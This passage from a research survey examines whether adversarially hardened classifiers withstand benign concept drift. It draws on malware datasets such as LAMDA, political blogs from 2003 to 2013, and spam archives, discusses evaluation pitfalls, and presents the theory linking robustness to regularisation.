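Comparing a hardened classifier with a retrained one shows whether hardening has practical value. Without this comparison, researchers may recommend hardening because it beats a frozen classifier that no company would leave in use for years. In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) compared a frozen detector with one updated every month on BODMAS, a collection of Windows programs covering 13 months. The average F1 was 0.966 for the frozen detector and 0.978 for the updated one, which leaves little room for any other protection to improve on retraining. Retraining doesn't have to follow a fixed schedule. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) retrained malware classifiers only when a statistical test detected drift,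 and lost little accuracy compared with regular retraining. Comparing two frozen classifiers, one hardened and one not, is still useful because it isolates the effect of hardening on the rate of decline.

Some periods are harder than others, and an upper bound on the score helps to identify them. Bošanský and colleagues obtain one by adding some examples from the test period to the training data, as if the engineers had predicted the future correctly. Suppose an ordinary classifier scores 0.70 and a hardened one 0.72. Hardening has achieved two thirds of the possible gain if the upper bound is 0.73, but only 8 percent if it is 0.95. Without the upper bound, researchers could dismiss the first result as trivial or blame drift for errors that even up-to-date training data would not prevent. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) proposes metrics that separate a model's adaptation from the difficulty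 of the data.

Researchers also need to compare detectors at the same false positive rate. Otherwise, a detector that simply flags more apps may look better at recognising new malware. When Kan and colleagues trained Drebin on data that was 95 percent malware, its average recall over 48 months rose from 0.39 to 0.75, but false alarms rose from 3,201 to 48,891. F1 penalises false alarms but does not limit them. In its drift contest, a shared Android benchmark described in *DeepTrust* (2025) ranks detectors by the AUT of their F1 scores on apps from 2020 to 2022, with no limit on false alarms. Researchers have to set the threshold using data older than the test period, and they still need to check the false positive rate in every period because harmless software changes too.

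Finally, researchers must not use the test years for tuning. Adversarial training has a budget, and a researcher who tries ten budgets and reports the one that does best on the test years has chosen it with hindsight. Readers could wrongly conclude that hardening protects against unknown future changes, when the researcher has fitted it to known ones. Kan and colleagues avoid this by holding back the latest part of the training period for tuning. Saul and colleagues train on the first month of BODMAS, tune on the second and test on the later months.

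### LAMDA: Android apps from 2013 to 2025

A dataset that spans many years lets researchers repeat a test from many starting points and distinguish a lasting decline from one bad year. Dated collections include an expanded set of political blogs from 2003 to 2013, a spam archive, and KronoDroid, a set of Android apps. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) is one of the longest for malware. It contains 1,008,381 Android apps, 369,906 of them malicious, and covers 2013 to 2025 except for 2015, for which the source archive had no usable entries. The malware includes 1,380 known families and about 150,000 apps with no identified relatives.

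Haque and colleagues trained four ordinary detectors on data from 2013 and 2014, leaving out the last month of each year to measure their starting performance. They then tested the frozen detectors on a near period, 2016 to 2017, and a far period, 2018 to 2025. The table gives the average F1 scores.

| Detector | Held-out months, 2013–2014 | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
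| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Neural network | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Linear classifier | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

The detectors failed by missing malware. LightGBM missed 1.7 percent of malware in the held-out months, 50.5 percent in the near period and 64.1 percent in the far period, while its false positive rate fell from 2.7 to 1.3 percent. F1 dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered somewhat between 2019 and 2022, and dropped again between 2023 and 2024.

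The starting scores may be slightly too high, because the test apps from December 2013 are older than much of the training data. A more serious problem affects the scores for the last few years, when malicious apps are scarce. Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps, which already breaks the third TESSERACT rule, but they found only 794 malicious apps for 2024 and 23 for 2025, against more than 44,000 harmless ones in each year. On average over the far period, LightGBM catches 35.9 percent of malware and wrongly flags 1.3 percent of harmless apps. With LAMDA's class proportions, a detector with exactly those rates every year would have an F1 of 0.52 in 2022, 0.34 in 2024 and 0.03 in 2025, so some of the late fall in F1 is probably due to the proportions. The miss rate does not depend on them, so the large decline in detection by 2016 and 2017 is real. However,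 the far-period average gives the 23 malicious apps of 2025 as much weight as the 41,648 of 2022.

LAMDA's feature list also draws on all the years, including those that should be hidden from a frozen detector. The effect is probably small, since Chen and colleagues found that completely new features mattered little. How researchers filter the features can matter more. When Haque and colleagues cut the list from 4,561 features to about 900, the linear classifier's miss rate in the near period fell from 56 to 46 percent and its F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.54. But its false positive rate rose from 4.7 to 17.1 percent, so the smaller list did not clearly make the classifier more resistant to drift.

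The size of the decline also depends on the dataset. On APIGraph, LightGBM's F1 fell from 0.86 in 2013 to 0.67 in 2014 and then averaged 0.68 from 2015 to 2018. CADE, a method for adapting to drift, had an F1 of 0.89 on APIGraph and 0.44 on LAMDA. A method that works well on one dataset may therefore work much less well on another.

### Weak dates and labels

Berruz Chungata and colleagues point out that the date a malicious program was written is rarely available. Researchers instead use the date it was last modified or collected. Android apps contain a modification date, but attackers can easily change it, and newer development tools remove it by default. Chow and colleagues compared other dates with the dates apps appeared on Google Play. For malware from 2022 and 2023, the date of first submission to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines, matched the Google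 Play dates hardly better than random dates did. Old malware also reappears years later, so a detector that catches it may seem to have withstood drift when it has only recognised an old program.

Labels usually come from VirusTotal too. In LAMDA, an app counts as malicious if at least four engines flag it and harmless if none do, and apps with one to three detections are left out. This removes many doubtful cases, so the test may be easier than real use. When Chow and colleagues rebuilt APIGraph with a threshold of two engines instead of 15, one detector's AUT for the last 18 months fell from 0.84 to 0.68. A lower threshold lets in more mislabelled apps and more malware that is hard to detect, so the drop may reflect both.

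Antivirus verdicts also change. Haque and colleagues rechecked the malware in LAMDA and found that 5.2 percent of the apps from 2017 now counted as harmless, compared with less than 1 percent in most other years. These changes are far too few to explain why detectors missed half the malware in the near period, but they could matter when two classifiers differ by only one or two points.

A change in where the apps come from can also look like drift. Chow and colleagues trained Drebin on apps from Google Play and got an F1 of 0.78 on other Google Play apps but 0.27 on apps from other markets, without comparing different periods. If an archive's mix of markets varies from year to year, a frozen detector may appear to get worse over time when only the source has changed. Researchers can check for this by reporting results for each market separately.

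### General dated benchmarks

Malware archives mix benign and adversarial drift, but most everyday data does not. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, assembled five dated datasets in which the changes come mainly from fashion, current events and changing practices:

| Data | Years | What the classifier predicts |
|---|---|---|
| American high-school portraits | 1930–2013 | Whether the student is male or female |
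| Satellite images | 2002–2017 | Type of land use |
| Hospital records | 2008–2019 | Readmission within 15 days, or death in hospital |
| News headlines | 2012–2018 | News category |
| Titles of scientific preprints | 2007–2022 | Research field |

Yao and colleagues' main test uses one fixed cut-off date. For the portraits, classifiers are trained on the years before 1970 and tested on later ones. A second test moves the cut-off forward and measures each classifier's average and worst performance over the next few periods. Performance fell by an average of 20 percent between the training years and the later years. Yao and colleagues chose only datasets on which performance dropped substantially, so this figure does not estimate how much drift usually lowers performance.

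Yao and colleagues compared 13 methods, including ordinary training but not adversarial training, and none closed the gap. The method most similar to adversarial training was GroupDRO, which concentrates on the group of training examples on which the classifier performs worst. They used spans of time as the groups, so GroupDRO prepares a classifier for the hardest past period, whereas adversarial training prepares it for altered inputs. GroupDRO did not improve substantially on ordinary training, but because of this difference, that result is only indirect evidence about adversarial training.

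Searches of the preprint literature found no test of an adversarially trained classifier on Wild-Time. This gap is significant because such a test would measure how hardening affects performance under drift caused mostly or entirely by something other than attackers. The nearest work is probably *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), which presents a method for keeping clinical predictions accurate over time. On simulated data, this method performed better in its worst period than the other methods did in theirs. A maximin method, which optimises for the worst case, did poorly throughout, and the paper attributes this to excessive caution. The researchers wrote the rules for the simulated drift, so neither result shows how the methods would perform on real patient records from later years.

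## The view that hardening also protects against drift: political blogs, 2003 to 2013

Political bloggers change their vocabulary in response to elections, wars and scandals, not to fool a classifier. Torkamani and Lowd (2014), in *On Robustness and Regularization of Structural Support Vector Machines*, tested whether preparing a classifier for an adversary also helps with this kind of change. They trained an ordinary and a hardened classifier on blogs from 2004 and tested both on blogs from 2003 to 2013. The hardened one often made substantially fewer errors outside the training year.

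Proponents of this view argue that a classifier trained on the worst permitted version of its data should do well on any input close to that data, whether an attacker or ordinary change altered the input. Such a classifier also cannot rely too heavily on a few features. If a political buzzword goes out of fashion, an ordinary classifier may lose most of its evidence, while a hardened one can still use the other words.

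Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, had already warned against giving too much weight to any single feature, especially where feature distributions change over time or sensors can fail. The same problem arises in medical diagnosis, where a classifier trained on complete sets of test results may be used on a patient who has not had one of the tests. The missing result changes the score just as it would if someone had left out the test to cause a wrong diagnosis.

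### From a worst-case change to a penalty on the weights

Let $w \cdot x$ be the score of a linear classifier with weights $w$. Suppose the input can change by any $\delta$ whose size, measured by some norm, is at most $B$. The furthest the score can fall is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le B}\,(-w\cdot\delta)=B\,\|w\|_*,\qquad \|w\|_*=\max_{\|u\|\le 1} w\cdot u$$

This holds because every permitted change is $B$ times a vector of size at most 1, and a change in the opposite direction has the same size. Here $\|w\|_*$ is the dual norm of the weights, which depends on how we measure the change.

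For text, a natural measure is the total number of words added or removed, which is the L1 norm of the change. In that case

$$|w\cdot\delta|\;\le\;\sum_i |w_i|\,|\delta_i|\;\le\;\max_i|w_i|\sum_i|\delta_i|\;\le\; B\max_i|w_i|$$

An adversary reaches this limit by using the whole budget on the feature with the largest absolute weight. The dual of the L1 norm is therefore the L∞ norm, which is that largest absolute weight. In the toy spam filter, the budget limited each feature separately, so the damage was proportional to the sum of the absolute weights.

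The next step is to train against this worst case. A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier trained with the hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-y\,w\cdot x)$, where $y$ is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. The loss is zero if the score $w\cdot x$ favours the correct class by at least 1, and otherwise equals the shortfall. A worst-case change increases the shortfall by $B\|w\|_*$, so training against such changes favours weights with a small dual norm.

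Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved an exact version of this result. Their adversary has a single budget $c$ for the whole training set and can spend it on one example or divide it among several. The worst total loss is then

$$\sum_i \max(0,\,1-y_i\,w\cdot x_i)+c\,\|w\|_*$$

which is the ordinary loss plus a penalty. The proof has two steps. First, moving example $i$ by $\delta_i$ raises its loss by at most $\|\delta_i\|\,\|w\|_*$, so all the moves together add at most $c\|w\|_*$. Second, the adversary can reach this maximum by spending everything on an example that the classifier already gets wrong, because the loss on that example grows with every further change in the harmful direction. Such an example always exists if no linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, which the theorem assumes.

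The adversarial training objective of Mądry and colleagues gives each example its own budget. The penalty then stays inside the hinge loss, and examples that the classifier gets right by a wide margin contribute nothing. Xu and colleagues consider separate budgets too conservative because such budgets allow every example to move in the worst direction at once.

Torkamani and Lowd extended the result to structural SVMs, which label many connected objects together. For blogs, the classifier scores each complete assignment of labels by which words appear in the blogs with each label and how many links join blogs with the same label. Training requires the correct assignment to outscore every alternative by a margin that grows with the number of wrong labels in the alternative. An adversary who changes words or links can alter the difference between two scores by $w\cdot\delta$. Since the limit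 on $\delta$ is the same for every alternative, training can handle the worst $\delta$ separately, and the result is again a penalty on the dual norm.

They proved this for changes confined to an ellipsoid, $\|M\delta\|\le 1$, where the matrix $M$ describes how hard each feature is to change. The penalty is then $\|M^{-1}w\|_*$, which is heavier for features that are easier to change. They derived a similar penalty for regions with flat faces. Torkamani (2014) acknowledged in *Adversarial Structured Output Prediction* that the guarantee covers only certain manipulations and only structural SVMs.

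### What happens when words disappear

Suppose two classifiers use the same three words, all typical of liberal blogs, and a positive score means "liberal". A liberal blog contains all three words, so its features are (1, 1, 1). The first classifier has weights (3, 0, 0) and the second has (1, 1, 1), so both give the blog a score of 3. If the first word goes out of use, the blog's features become (0, 1, 1). The first classifier's score then falls to 0, while the second's falls only to 2.

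An adversary facing the first classifier would always remove the first word, but changes in fashion aren't chosen to hurt the classifier. If the second and third words disappear instead, the first classifier, with its concentrated weights, does better, scoring 3 to the second's 1. If all three disappear because bloggers have moved on to another topic, both scores are 0.

If one word disappears, and each word is equally likely to be lost, both classifiers score 2 on average. The second is still more reliable, because it always scores 2, while the first has no evidence left one time in three. But this advantage depends on the threshold. If a blog needed a score above 2.5 to count as liberal, the first classifier would fail one time in three and the second every time.

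One side can also start using the other side's words. If conservative bloggers take up the second and third words, a conservative blog with features (0, 1, 1) gets a score of 2 from the second classifier, which wrongly labels it liberal, and 0 from the first.

The argument for spreading the weights is therefore strongest if the words with the largest weights are also the most likely to lose their predictive value. There is some reason to expect this in the blog data, because the researchers selected words that predicted a blog's politics well in October 2004, a few weeks before a presidential election. Some were probably campaign terms that soon disappeared, and others may have looked more informative than they were because the training set was small. But a word can also have a large weight because it is a lasting sign of political allegiance, such as a party's name, and reducing that weight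 would be a mistake.

The measure used for the budget also matters. Suppose a typical liberal blog uses the first of three words three times and the other two once each, so its features are (3, 1, 1), and the classifier has to give it a score of 5. The table shows the weights that produce this score with the smallest penalty.

| What the budget limits | What the penalty measures | Weights | Score without the first word | Score without the other two |
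|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total change (L1) | Largest weight | (1, 1, 1) | 2 | 3 |
| Straight-line distance (L2) | Length of the weight vector | (1.36, 0.45, 0.45) | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Change to each feature (L∞) | Sum of absolute weights | (1.67, 0, 0) | 0 | 5 |

Only the L1 budget makes all the weights equal. The L∞ budget, which researchers often use for images, leaves the classifier in this example relying on a single word. Torkamani and Lowd used an L1 budget for the blogs, so their explanation does not apply to every hardened classifier.

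### A guarantee for small movements

The worst-case bound described earlier holds for any classifier and any loss. If drift moves an old example $(x,y)$ by some $\delta$ in the perturbation set $S$ and leaves its label unchanged, then

$$L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\;\le\;\max_{\delta'\in S}L(\theta,\,x+\delta',\,y)$$

because the maximum covers the actual change. Averaging both sides over the old examples shows that the later loss cannot exceed the adversarial loss. Strictly, the adversarial loss here is the average over the whole old distribution, which may be higher than the average over the training examples.

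The later examples don't have to be edited copies of the old ones. Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, note that a limit on how far each example moves corresponds to a limit on the ∞-Wasserstein distance between two distributions. Roughly, this distance is at most $\varepsilon$ if we can pair the old examples with the new ones so that the two examples in each pair have the same label and are at most $\varepsilon$ apart. The blogs of 2008 could therefore count as a small shift from those of 2004 even if different people wrote them.

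Because the two examples in a pair must have the same label, the class proportions cannot change. The guarantee weakens gradually if some pairs break the conditions. If 10 percent of the pairs have different labels or lie too far apart, the later error rate can exceed the adversarial error rate by at most 10 percentage points.

But the guarantee is only an upper limit on the loss, so it does not show that a hardened classifier will beat an ordinary one. If the budget allows any two of the three words to disappear, the weights (1, 1, 1) and (3, 0, 0) from the earlier example have worst possible scores of 1 and 0, which correspond to logistic losses of 0.31 and 0.69. The spread weights therefore have the better guarantee. However, if the second and third words are the ones that disappear, the concentrated weights do better, with a loss of 0.05 against 0.31 for the spread weights.

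Hardening can also make a classifier start from a higher loss. Mehrabi and colleagues showed that the weights that minimise the adversarial loss can differ from those that minimise the ordinary loss, even with unlimited training data. In linear regression, where the prediction is a number and the loss is the squared error, they considered an adversary that can shift the whole distribution by a limited root-mean-square distance $\varepsilon$. The adversarial loss is then

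$$\left(\sqrt{\text{ordinary loss}}+\varepsilon\,\|\theta\|_2\right)^2$$

so training may accept a higher ordinary loss in return for smaller weights. The conflict is not universal. In a simple two-class problem with normally distributed features, it disappeared when they measured changes by straight-line distance.

For changes over many years, the guarantee may be too loose to be useful. Xu and colleagues' reasoning implies that the average hinge loss of a linear classifier can rise by at most the average movement multiplied by the dual norm of the weights. If the largest weight is 0.1 and 30 of 250 tracked words change in an average blog, the loss could rise by as much as 3. A classifier with all its weights set to zero, which has learned nothing, has a hinge loss of only 1. Experiments are needed to tell whether hardening helps with drift this large.

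### Eleven years of political blogs

The blog data began with 1,490 blogs that Adamic and Glance had collected around the 2004 US presidential election. The collection included the links between the blogs and a label for each blog, either liberal or conservative. Torkamani and Lowd added the text of the blogs from the Internet Archive. For each year from 2003 to 2013, they took the snapshot closest to 10 October and removed blogs that had been inactive for the eight months around that date. Torkamani's doctoral thesis, *Robust Large Margin Approaches for Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2016), describes the experiment in detail.

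The researchers divided the blogs into three separate sub-networks. They trained on one, tuned on another and tested on the third, then rotated the roles. For each training set they chose the 250 words with the highest mutual information, a measure of how much the presence of a word reveals about the label. They did all training and tuning on the 2004 snapshot, then tested the classifiers on every year from 2003 to 2013 without updating them.

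Both classifiers were structural SVMs that used words and links, and both had an ordinary L2 penalty. The hardened classifier had a second penalty, which the researchers derived from an imagined adversary with one budget for changing words across the network and another for changing links. If both budgets equal $B$, the derivation gives a penalty of $4B$ times the largest weight. The factor of 4 comes from having two labels and from merging the two budgets into one limit. The researchers tuned the strength of each penalty and allowed a value of zero, so tuning could switch off either one.

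In 2004 the two classifiers were about equally accurate. Both made more errors in the years before and after, but the hardened one's error rate was "often substantially lower", apparently not in every year. Torkamani and Lowd plotted the yearly averages as two curves on a scale from 10 to 40 percent error but gave no table of values. They attribute the lower error rate to the penalty on the largest weight, which stops the classifier from relying on a few words that may go out of fashion.

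The experiment has two strengths. The drift was benign, because bloggers had no reason to hide their politics from this classifier, and the researchers tuned the penalty only on 2004 data, so they did not choose a budget with hindsight. The 2003 result comes from older data, so it is not a forecast, but it shows whether the classifier had learned patterns peculiar to 2004.

In the slides *Adversarial Statistical Relational AI*, Lowd (2016) drew the broad conclusion from this work and an earlier study that the models were robust both to malicious adversaries and to "non-malicious concept drift". The earlier study gives weaker support for the claim about drift.

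### Shorter tests on blogs and news

In *Convex Adversarial Collective Classification*, Torkamani and Lowd (2013) trained directly against a simulated adversary instead of adding a penalty. The adversary could change a fixed number of word features anywhere in the network but could not add or remove links. They compared ordinary and hardened versions of two classifiers, one that used only words and one that also used links.

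In a longer report with the same title, Torkamani (2013) explains that they collected the political blog text on four dates in 2012, in early and late February and early and late May, and used 100 words as features. They tuned the classifiers on the two February collections, trained them on early May and tested them on late May. Tuning could therefore take account of some real drift, unlike in the later experiment, where all the tuning data came from 2004.

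The second dataset consisted of Reuters news articles about crude oil, grain, trade and currency markets. The researchers divided them into seven successive periods of 300 to 400 articles each, chose 200 words as features, and linked each article to the two most similar ones. They trained on one period and tested on the next, which was also a test of benign drift.

The hardened classifier with links clearly did best when the simulated adversary attacked the test data. Without an attack, it performed about as well as the ordinary classifier with links, and appeared slightly better on the blogs. Preparing for an adversary who could change 20 percent of the features, rather than for none, raised the error on unattacked Reuters articles by less than 1 percent and slightly lowered it on unattacked blogs.

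Torkamani and Lowd suggested that the gain on the blogs might be due to heavy drift in that data. This is hard to accept without further evidence, because the training and test pages were only a few weeks apart. The two studies' results would be consistent if hardening helped more as the data moved further from the training period. However, the studies also used different words, training methods and tuning data, so the longer interval is only one possible reason for the larger gain in the second study.

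Flipping up to 25 percent of the features at random had little effect on any of the four classifiers. This agrees with the earlier calculation that random changes to many features largely cancel out. If ordinary classifiers can withstand scattered changes of this size, the errors on later blogs probably come from coordinated changes, as when many bloggers drop the same word or start using it differently.

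The 2013 study also led to the penalty in the 2014 one. The ordinary classifier gave very large weights to a few words, while the hardened one kept its weights within a narrow range, which suggested limiting the largest weight directly. In his slides, Lowd says the two approaches are equivalent, though under a slightly different model of the adversary.

### Other explanations for the gain

Both classifiers had a tuned L2 penalty, so the gain on the later blogs did not come simply from comparing a regularised classifier with an unregularised one. But Xu and colleagues showed that an L2 penalty is itself equivalent to preparing for an adversary with an L2 budget, and Torkamani and Lowd derive the same equivalence for structural SVMs. The experiment therefore compared one kind of hardening with a combination of two, which is a less clear-cut contrast than the words "robust" and "non-robust"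 suggest.

The hardened classifier also had an extra setting to tune, its budget. Torkamani and Lowd tuned both classifiers on 2004 data, so the extra setting would not automatically help in later years. But the two classifiers were about equally accurate in 2004, so the tuning data may have given little reason to prefer one budget over another, and the chosen budget could have worked well later partly by luck. They do not report which budgets they selected or how others would have performed. Plotting the error in later years against the budget would show whether the gain depended on one fortunate choice. Without the selected values, readers also cannot judge whether the later blogs stayed within the budget, as the guarantee requires.

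Another weakness is that the experiment had only three training sets. The error rates for 2005 to 2013 all come from the same three pairs of trained classifiers, so they are not nine independent results. If one hardened classifier happened to learn words that stayed predictive for unusually long, it would look better in every year.

Links make this problem worse, because a classifier that uses them can spread a mistake from one blog to its neighbours. In the 2013 study, the error of the ordinary classifier with links jumped under attack because the links had become misleading in one or two of the eight test folds. A similar failure could occur without an attack. If a classifier had an error rate of 20 percent on two sub-networks and 45 percent on the third, its average would be about 28 percent, and the 8-point gap between it and a rival with 20 percent error on all three would come entirely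 from one sub-network.

The data also covers only part of the drift that a working classifier would encounter. The 2013 test includes only blogs that remained active, which may have changed less than those that closed. It also excludes blogs founded after the original collection, whose writers may use words that no blog in the collection used. The comparison within a year is still fair, since both classifiers are tested on the same blogs.

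The researchers describe collecting new text for each year but not new labels or links, so the labels and links may have changed less than the text. If they kept the 2004 labels, a classifier that recognised a blogger's change of sides would be marked wrong. If they also kept the 2004 links, part of the input did not drift. A classifier that relied more on links than on words would then hold up better over time, whether or not it had spread its weights among the words. Testing both classifiers without links would settle whether the links explain the result.

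Even if the gain is real, it may not depend on modeling an adversary. A penalty on the largest weight gives the same classifier whether an engineer derives it from an attack or just decides that no word should count for too much. Lowd lists "When is adversarial modeling unnecessary?" among the open questions. Other methods of spreading the weights might work equally well. The L2 penalty is lower for (1, 1, 1) than for (3, 0, 0) when both give the same score, although it leaves more weight on the strongest feature than an L∞ penalty does. Globerson and Roweis considered penalties like L2 too generic to protect against a specific kind of change, but the blog experiment did not test whether a stronger L2 penalty would have been enough.

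Dropout, another alternative, removes features at random during training, which teaches the classifier not to rely on any one of them and imitates writers who happen to use a synonym. In his thesis, Torkamani develops a version for SVMs to protect against adversaries who make many random changes, but the test on later blogs did not include it. A fair comparison would tune the L2 penalty, the limit on the largest weight and dropout on the same early data, then test all of them on the later years. If they performed equally well, the blog results would support spreading the weights rather than adversarial training in particular. That seems the more cautious reading for now, since the researchers' own explanation depends on the weights and not on any resemblance between bloggers and attackers.

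The experiment also had no retraining baseline. A blog's political side rarely changes, so the researchers could have attached the 2004 labels to each year's new text from the training blogs and retrained the classifier without paying anyone to label more data. Horne and colleagues used a similar shortcut for their news articles, and weekly retraining worked well there. If yearly retraining did as well for the blogs, the hardened classifier would be useful mainly where new text is hard to collect.

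## Spam filters trained against an adversary and tested on later mail

Spam archives contain far more dated examples than the political blogs, but much of the change in them comes from people trying to get past filters. Two groups of researchers trained filters against a simulated spammer, using only the oldest mail in an archive, and tested them on later mail. Both groups' filters held up better than ordinary ones. It is less clear that training against a spammer explains the whole gain, or that these filters would still do better than ordinary ones that were regularly retrained.

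### The filter and the senders as players in a game

Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, describe filtering as a game with two players. One is the filter's designer, who chooses the weights $w$. The other stands for everyone who sends mail, honest or not, and replaces each training message $x_i$ with an altered version $\dot x_i$. The label $y_i$ is 1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. In the logistic version, with $n$ equally important messages, the designer's loss is

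$$\frac1n\sum_i\log\left(1+e^{-y_i\,w\cdot\dot x_i}\right)+\frac{\rho_f}{2}\|w\|_2^2$$

and the senders' loss is

$$\frac1n\sum_i\log\left(1+e^{\,w\cdot\dot x_i}\right)+\frac{\rho_s}{2n}\sum_i\|\dot x_i-x_i\|_2^2$$

The designer's loss function penalizes wrong answers and large weights. The senders' loss function penalizes a high spam score for any message, whatever its true class, and any alteration to the message. A large $\rho_s$ increases the penalty for alterations.

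These senders, unlike the adversary in Mądry and colleagues' objective, never try to make legitimate mail look like spam, because honest senders also want their mail delivered. Brückner and colleagues consider the worst-case assumption too pessimistic for spam, because a spammer wants to make money, not to maximize the filter's errors.

Setting the derivative of the senders' loss to zero gives their best reply to a fixed filter:

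$$\dot x_i=x_i-\frac{\sigma(w\cdot\dot x_i)}{\rho_s}\,w$$

Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the probability of spam that the filter assigns to the altered message. Each message moves in the direction opposite to the weights, and it moves further the higher this probability is. For the toy filter with weights (2, −1) and $\rho_s = 8$, the spam message (1, 0.5) moves to about (0.82, 0.59), and its score falls from 1.5 to 1.04. A legitimate message with a score of −3 moves a sixteenth as far.

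The designer would then want different weights, which would call for different alterations. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices at which neither player can do better by changing only their own. One of the paper's two algorithms finds it as follows:

1. Start with some weights and the unaltered training mail.
2. Find better weights against the current alterations, and better alterations against the current weights.
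3. Move both part of the way towards these, with a step short enough to bring the pair closer to equilibrium.
4. Repeat until neither changes noticeably.

The designer keeps the final weights and uses them on real mail. The altered messages have no further use.

If the game has several equilibria, the designer may prepare for one while the senders act on another, and the result can be arbitrarily bad for both. Brückner and colleagues proved that the logistic version has exactly one equilibrium if $\rho_f\rho_s\ge 1$, that is, if large weights and large alterations are together penalized heavily enough. But they could not be certain that real spammers behave as the equilibrium predicts, so the tests on later mail matter.

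### Later mail from four collections

Brückner and colleagues sorted four collections of mail by date. They trained filters on small samples from the 2,000 oldest messages (200 spam and 200 legitimate, where they state the number), tuned them on the next 2,000, and tested them on the rest without retraining.

They also ran a test with no passage of time, taking both the training and the test messages from the oldest mail. The table gives the F1 scores of ordinary and hardened logistic regression in that test, first on unaltered messages and then on messages that a simulated sender had altered according to the equilibrium.

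| Collection | Period | Ordinary, unaltered | Hardened, unaltered | Ordinary, altered | Hardened, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 2007–2010 | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 1999–2006 | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Researchers' own mail | 2005–2010 | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| TREC 2007 | April–July 2007 | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

Hardening lowered the score on unaltered old mail in every collection, most of all for the email provider. On later mail, the hardened filters usually scored higher than the ordinary ones. The researchers divided each collection's test mail into 20 successive batches, 80 in all. The hardened logistic regression scored significantly higher than the ordinary one in 59 batches and significantly lower in 5. The hardened SVM scored significantly higher than the ordinary SVM in 65 batches and significantly lower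 in 2.

This is good evidence that the hardened filters resisted drift rather than being better filters overall, since a general advantage should have appeared on the old mail too. The exception, TREC 2007, is consistent with this. All the methods performed about equally well on it, but it covers only about three months, and the researchers believe that the mail hardly changed in that time.

The same experiment included the Invar-SVM, a filter that builds on the work of Globerson and Roweis. It is trained for the worst an adversary could do by deleting up to 25 words from each spam message, so it is the closest of the group to adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues define it. It beat the ordinary SVM in 20 batches and lost to it in 30, although the paper's text ranks it higher. Yet in *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016), the Invar-SVM was one of only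 two filters that became more secure against simulated attacks on the TREC 2007 mail. A filter can evidently resist a simulated attack well and still gain little on real later mail.

The parameter $\rho_s$, which sets how much alteration the filter is trained to handle, is hard to choose in practice. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate it from the newest of the old mail, but the F1 score there hardly varied with $\rho_s$, while the score on the test mail varied much more. They settled on 8 for logistic regression and 2 for the SVM in all four collections. The method worked on such different mail with one setting per classifier, which counts in its favour, but a designer with only past mail would have had little basis for choosing that setting.

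Bošanský and colleagues later summarised this study as finding that the F-measure (another name for F1) fell by up to 17 percent for ordinary filters and up to 7 percent for hardened ones. The experiments section of the 2012 paper states neither figure and shows the decline only in graphs. A fall of 17 points would fit on the graphs for the email provider (scaled from 0.76 to 0.94) and the researchers' own mail, but not on the graph for the mailing lists (0.87 to 0.99). The summary's figures are therefore best read as worst cases in one or two collections, not typical losses.

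### A four-year comparison with naive Bayes

According to Bošanský and colleagues, a naive Bayes filter in *Predictive defense against evolving adversaries* (Colbaugh and Glass, 2012) fell from 97 to 75 percent accuracy over four years, while a game-trained filter stayed above 95 percent.

What appears to be the same test is described in detail by Colbaugh, Glass and Bauer (2012), in *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics*. Their filter solves

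$$\min_w\max_a\left[\sum_i \text{loss}\big(y_i,\,w\cdot(x_i+a)\big)-\alpha\|a\|^3+\beta\|w\|^3\right]$$

where $a$ is the attacker's alteration, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the cost of large alterations and large weights. The loss is the squared error, which grows with the square of the alteration, so the cubed penalty eventually outweighs it and keeps the attack finite.

As printed, the formula adds the same $a$ to every message, including legitimate mail. It therefore describes a shift in all mail, like the new mail program in the earlier example, except that the attacker picks the most harmful direction. A filter trained this way may handle some benign drift better than one trained against changes to spam alone, but nobody has tested that.

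Colbaugh and colleagues trained both filters once, on the 1,000 oldest spam and 1,000 oldest legitimate messages, and tested them on equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages from the next 16 quarters. The game-trained filter had "almost no degradation" and naive Bayes "a substantial drop". The decline again appears only in a graph. The text gives an accuracy of about 97 percent for naive Bayes, but that was measured by cross-validation on the training data. It does not give the 75 or 95 percent figures, which come from the later summary.

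A larger problem is that the two filters differed in more than the simulated attacker. One was naive Bayes, and the other was a linear classifier that compressed about 250,000 word features into 20 and had a penalty on its weights. There was no control in which the same linear classifier was trained with $a=0$, so the comparison can't show how much of the advantage came from the simulated attacker.

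The mail may also be the same as in the mailing-list collection of Brückner and colleagues, in which case the studies are not independent. It consisted of about 128,000 messages from 1999 to 2006, taken from public sources and from Bruce Guenter's spam trap (addresses that exist only to attract spam). The Brückner collection has 128,117 messages from the same years and draws on the same spam trap. The ordinary SVM and logistic regression apparently kept F1 scores of at least about 0.87 on that collection, so if the mail is the same, a fall to 75 percent accuracy would be due in good part to the weakness of naive Bayes. This comparison is only suggestive, because the measures, class proportions and test dates differ.

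### Spam from 2000 to 2016, and one company's mail

*Methods for Analyzing the Evolution of Email Spam* (Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda, 2018), a University of Oregon master's thesis supervised by Lowd, covers a much longer period. Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda trained an ordinary logistic regression filter on each year of Guenter's spam from 2000 to 2016 and tested each filter on the other years.

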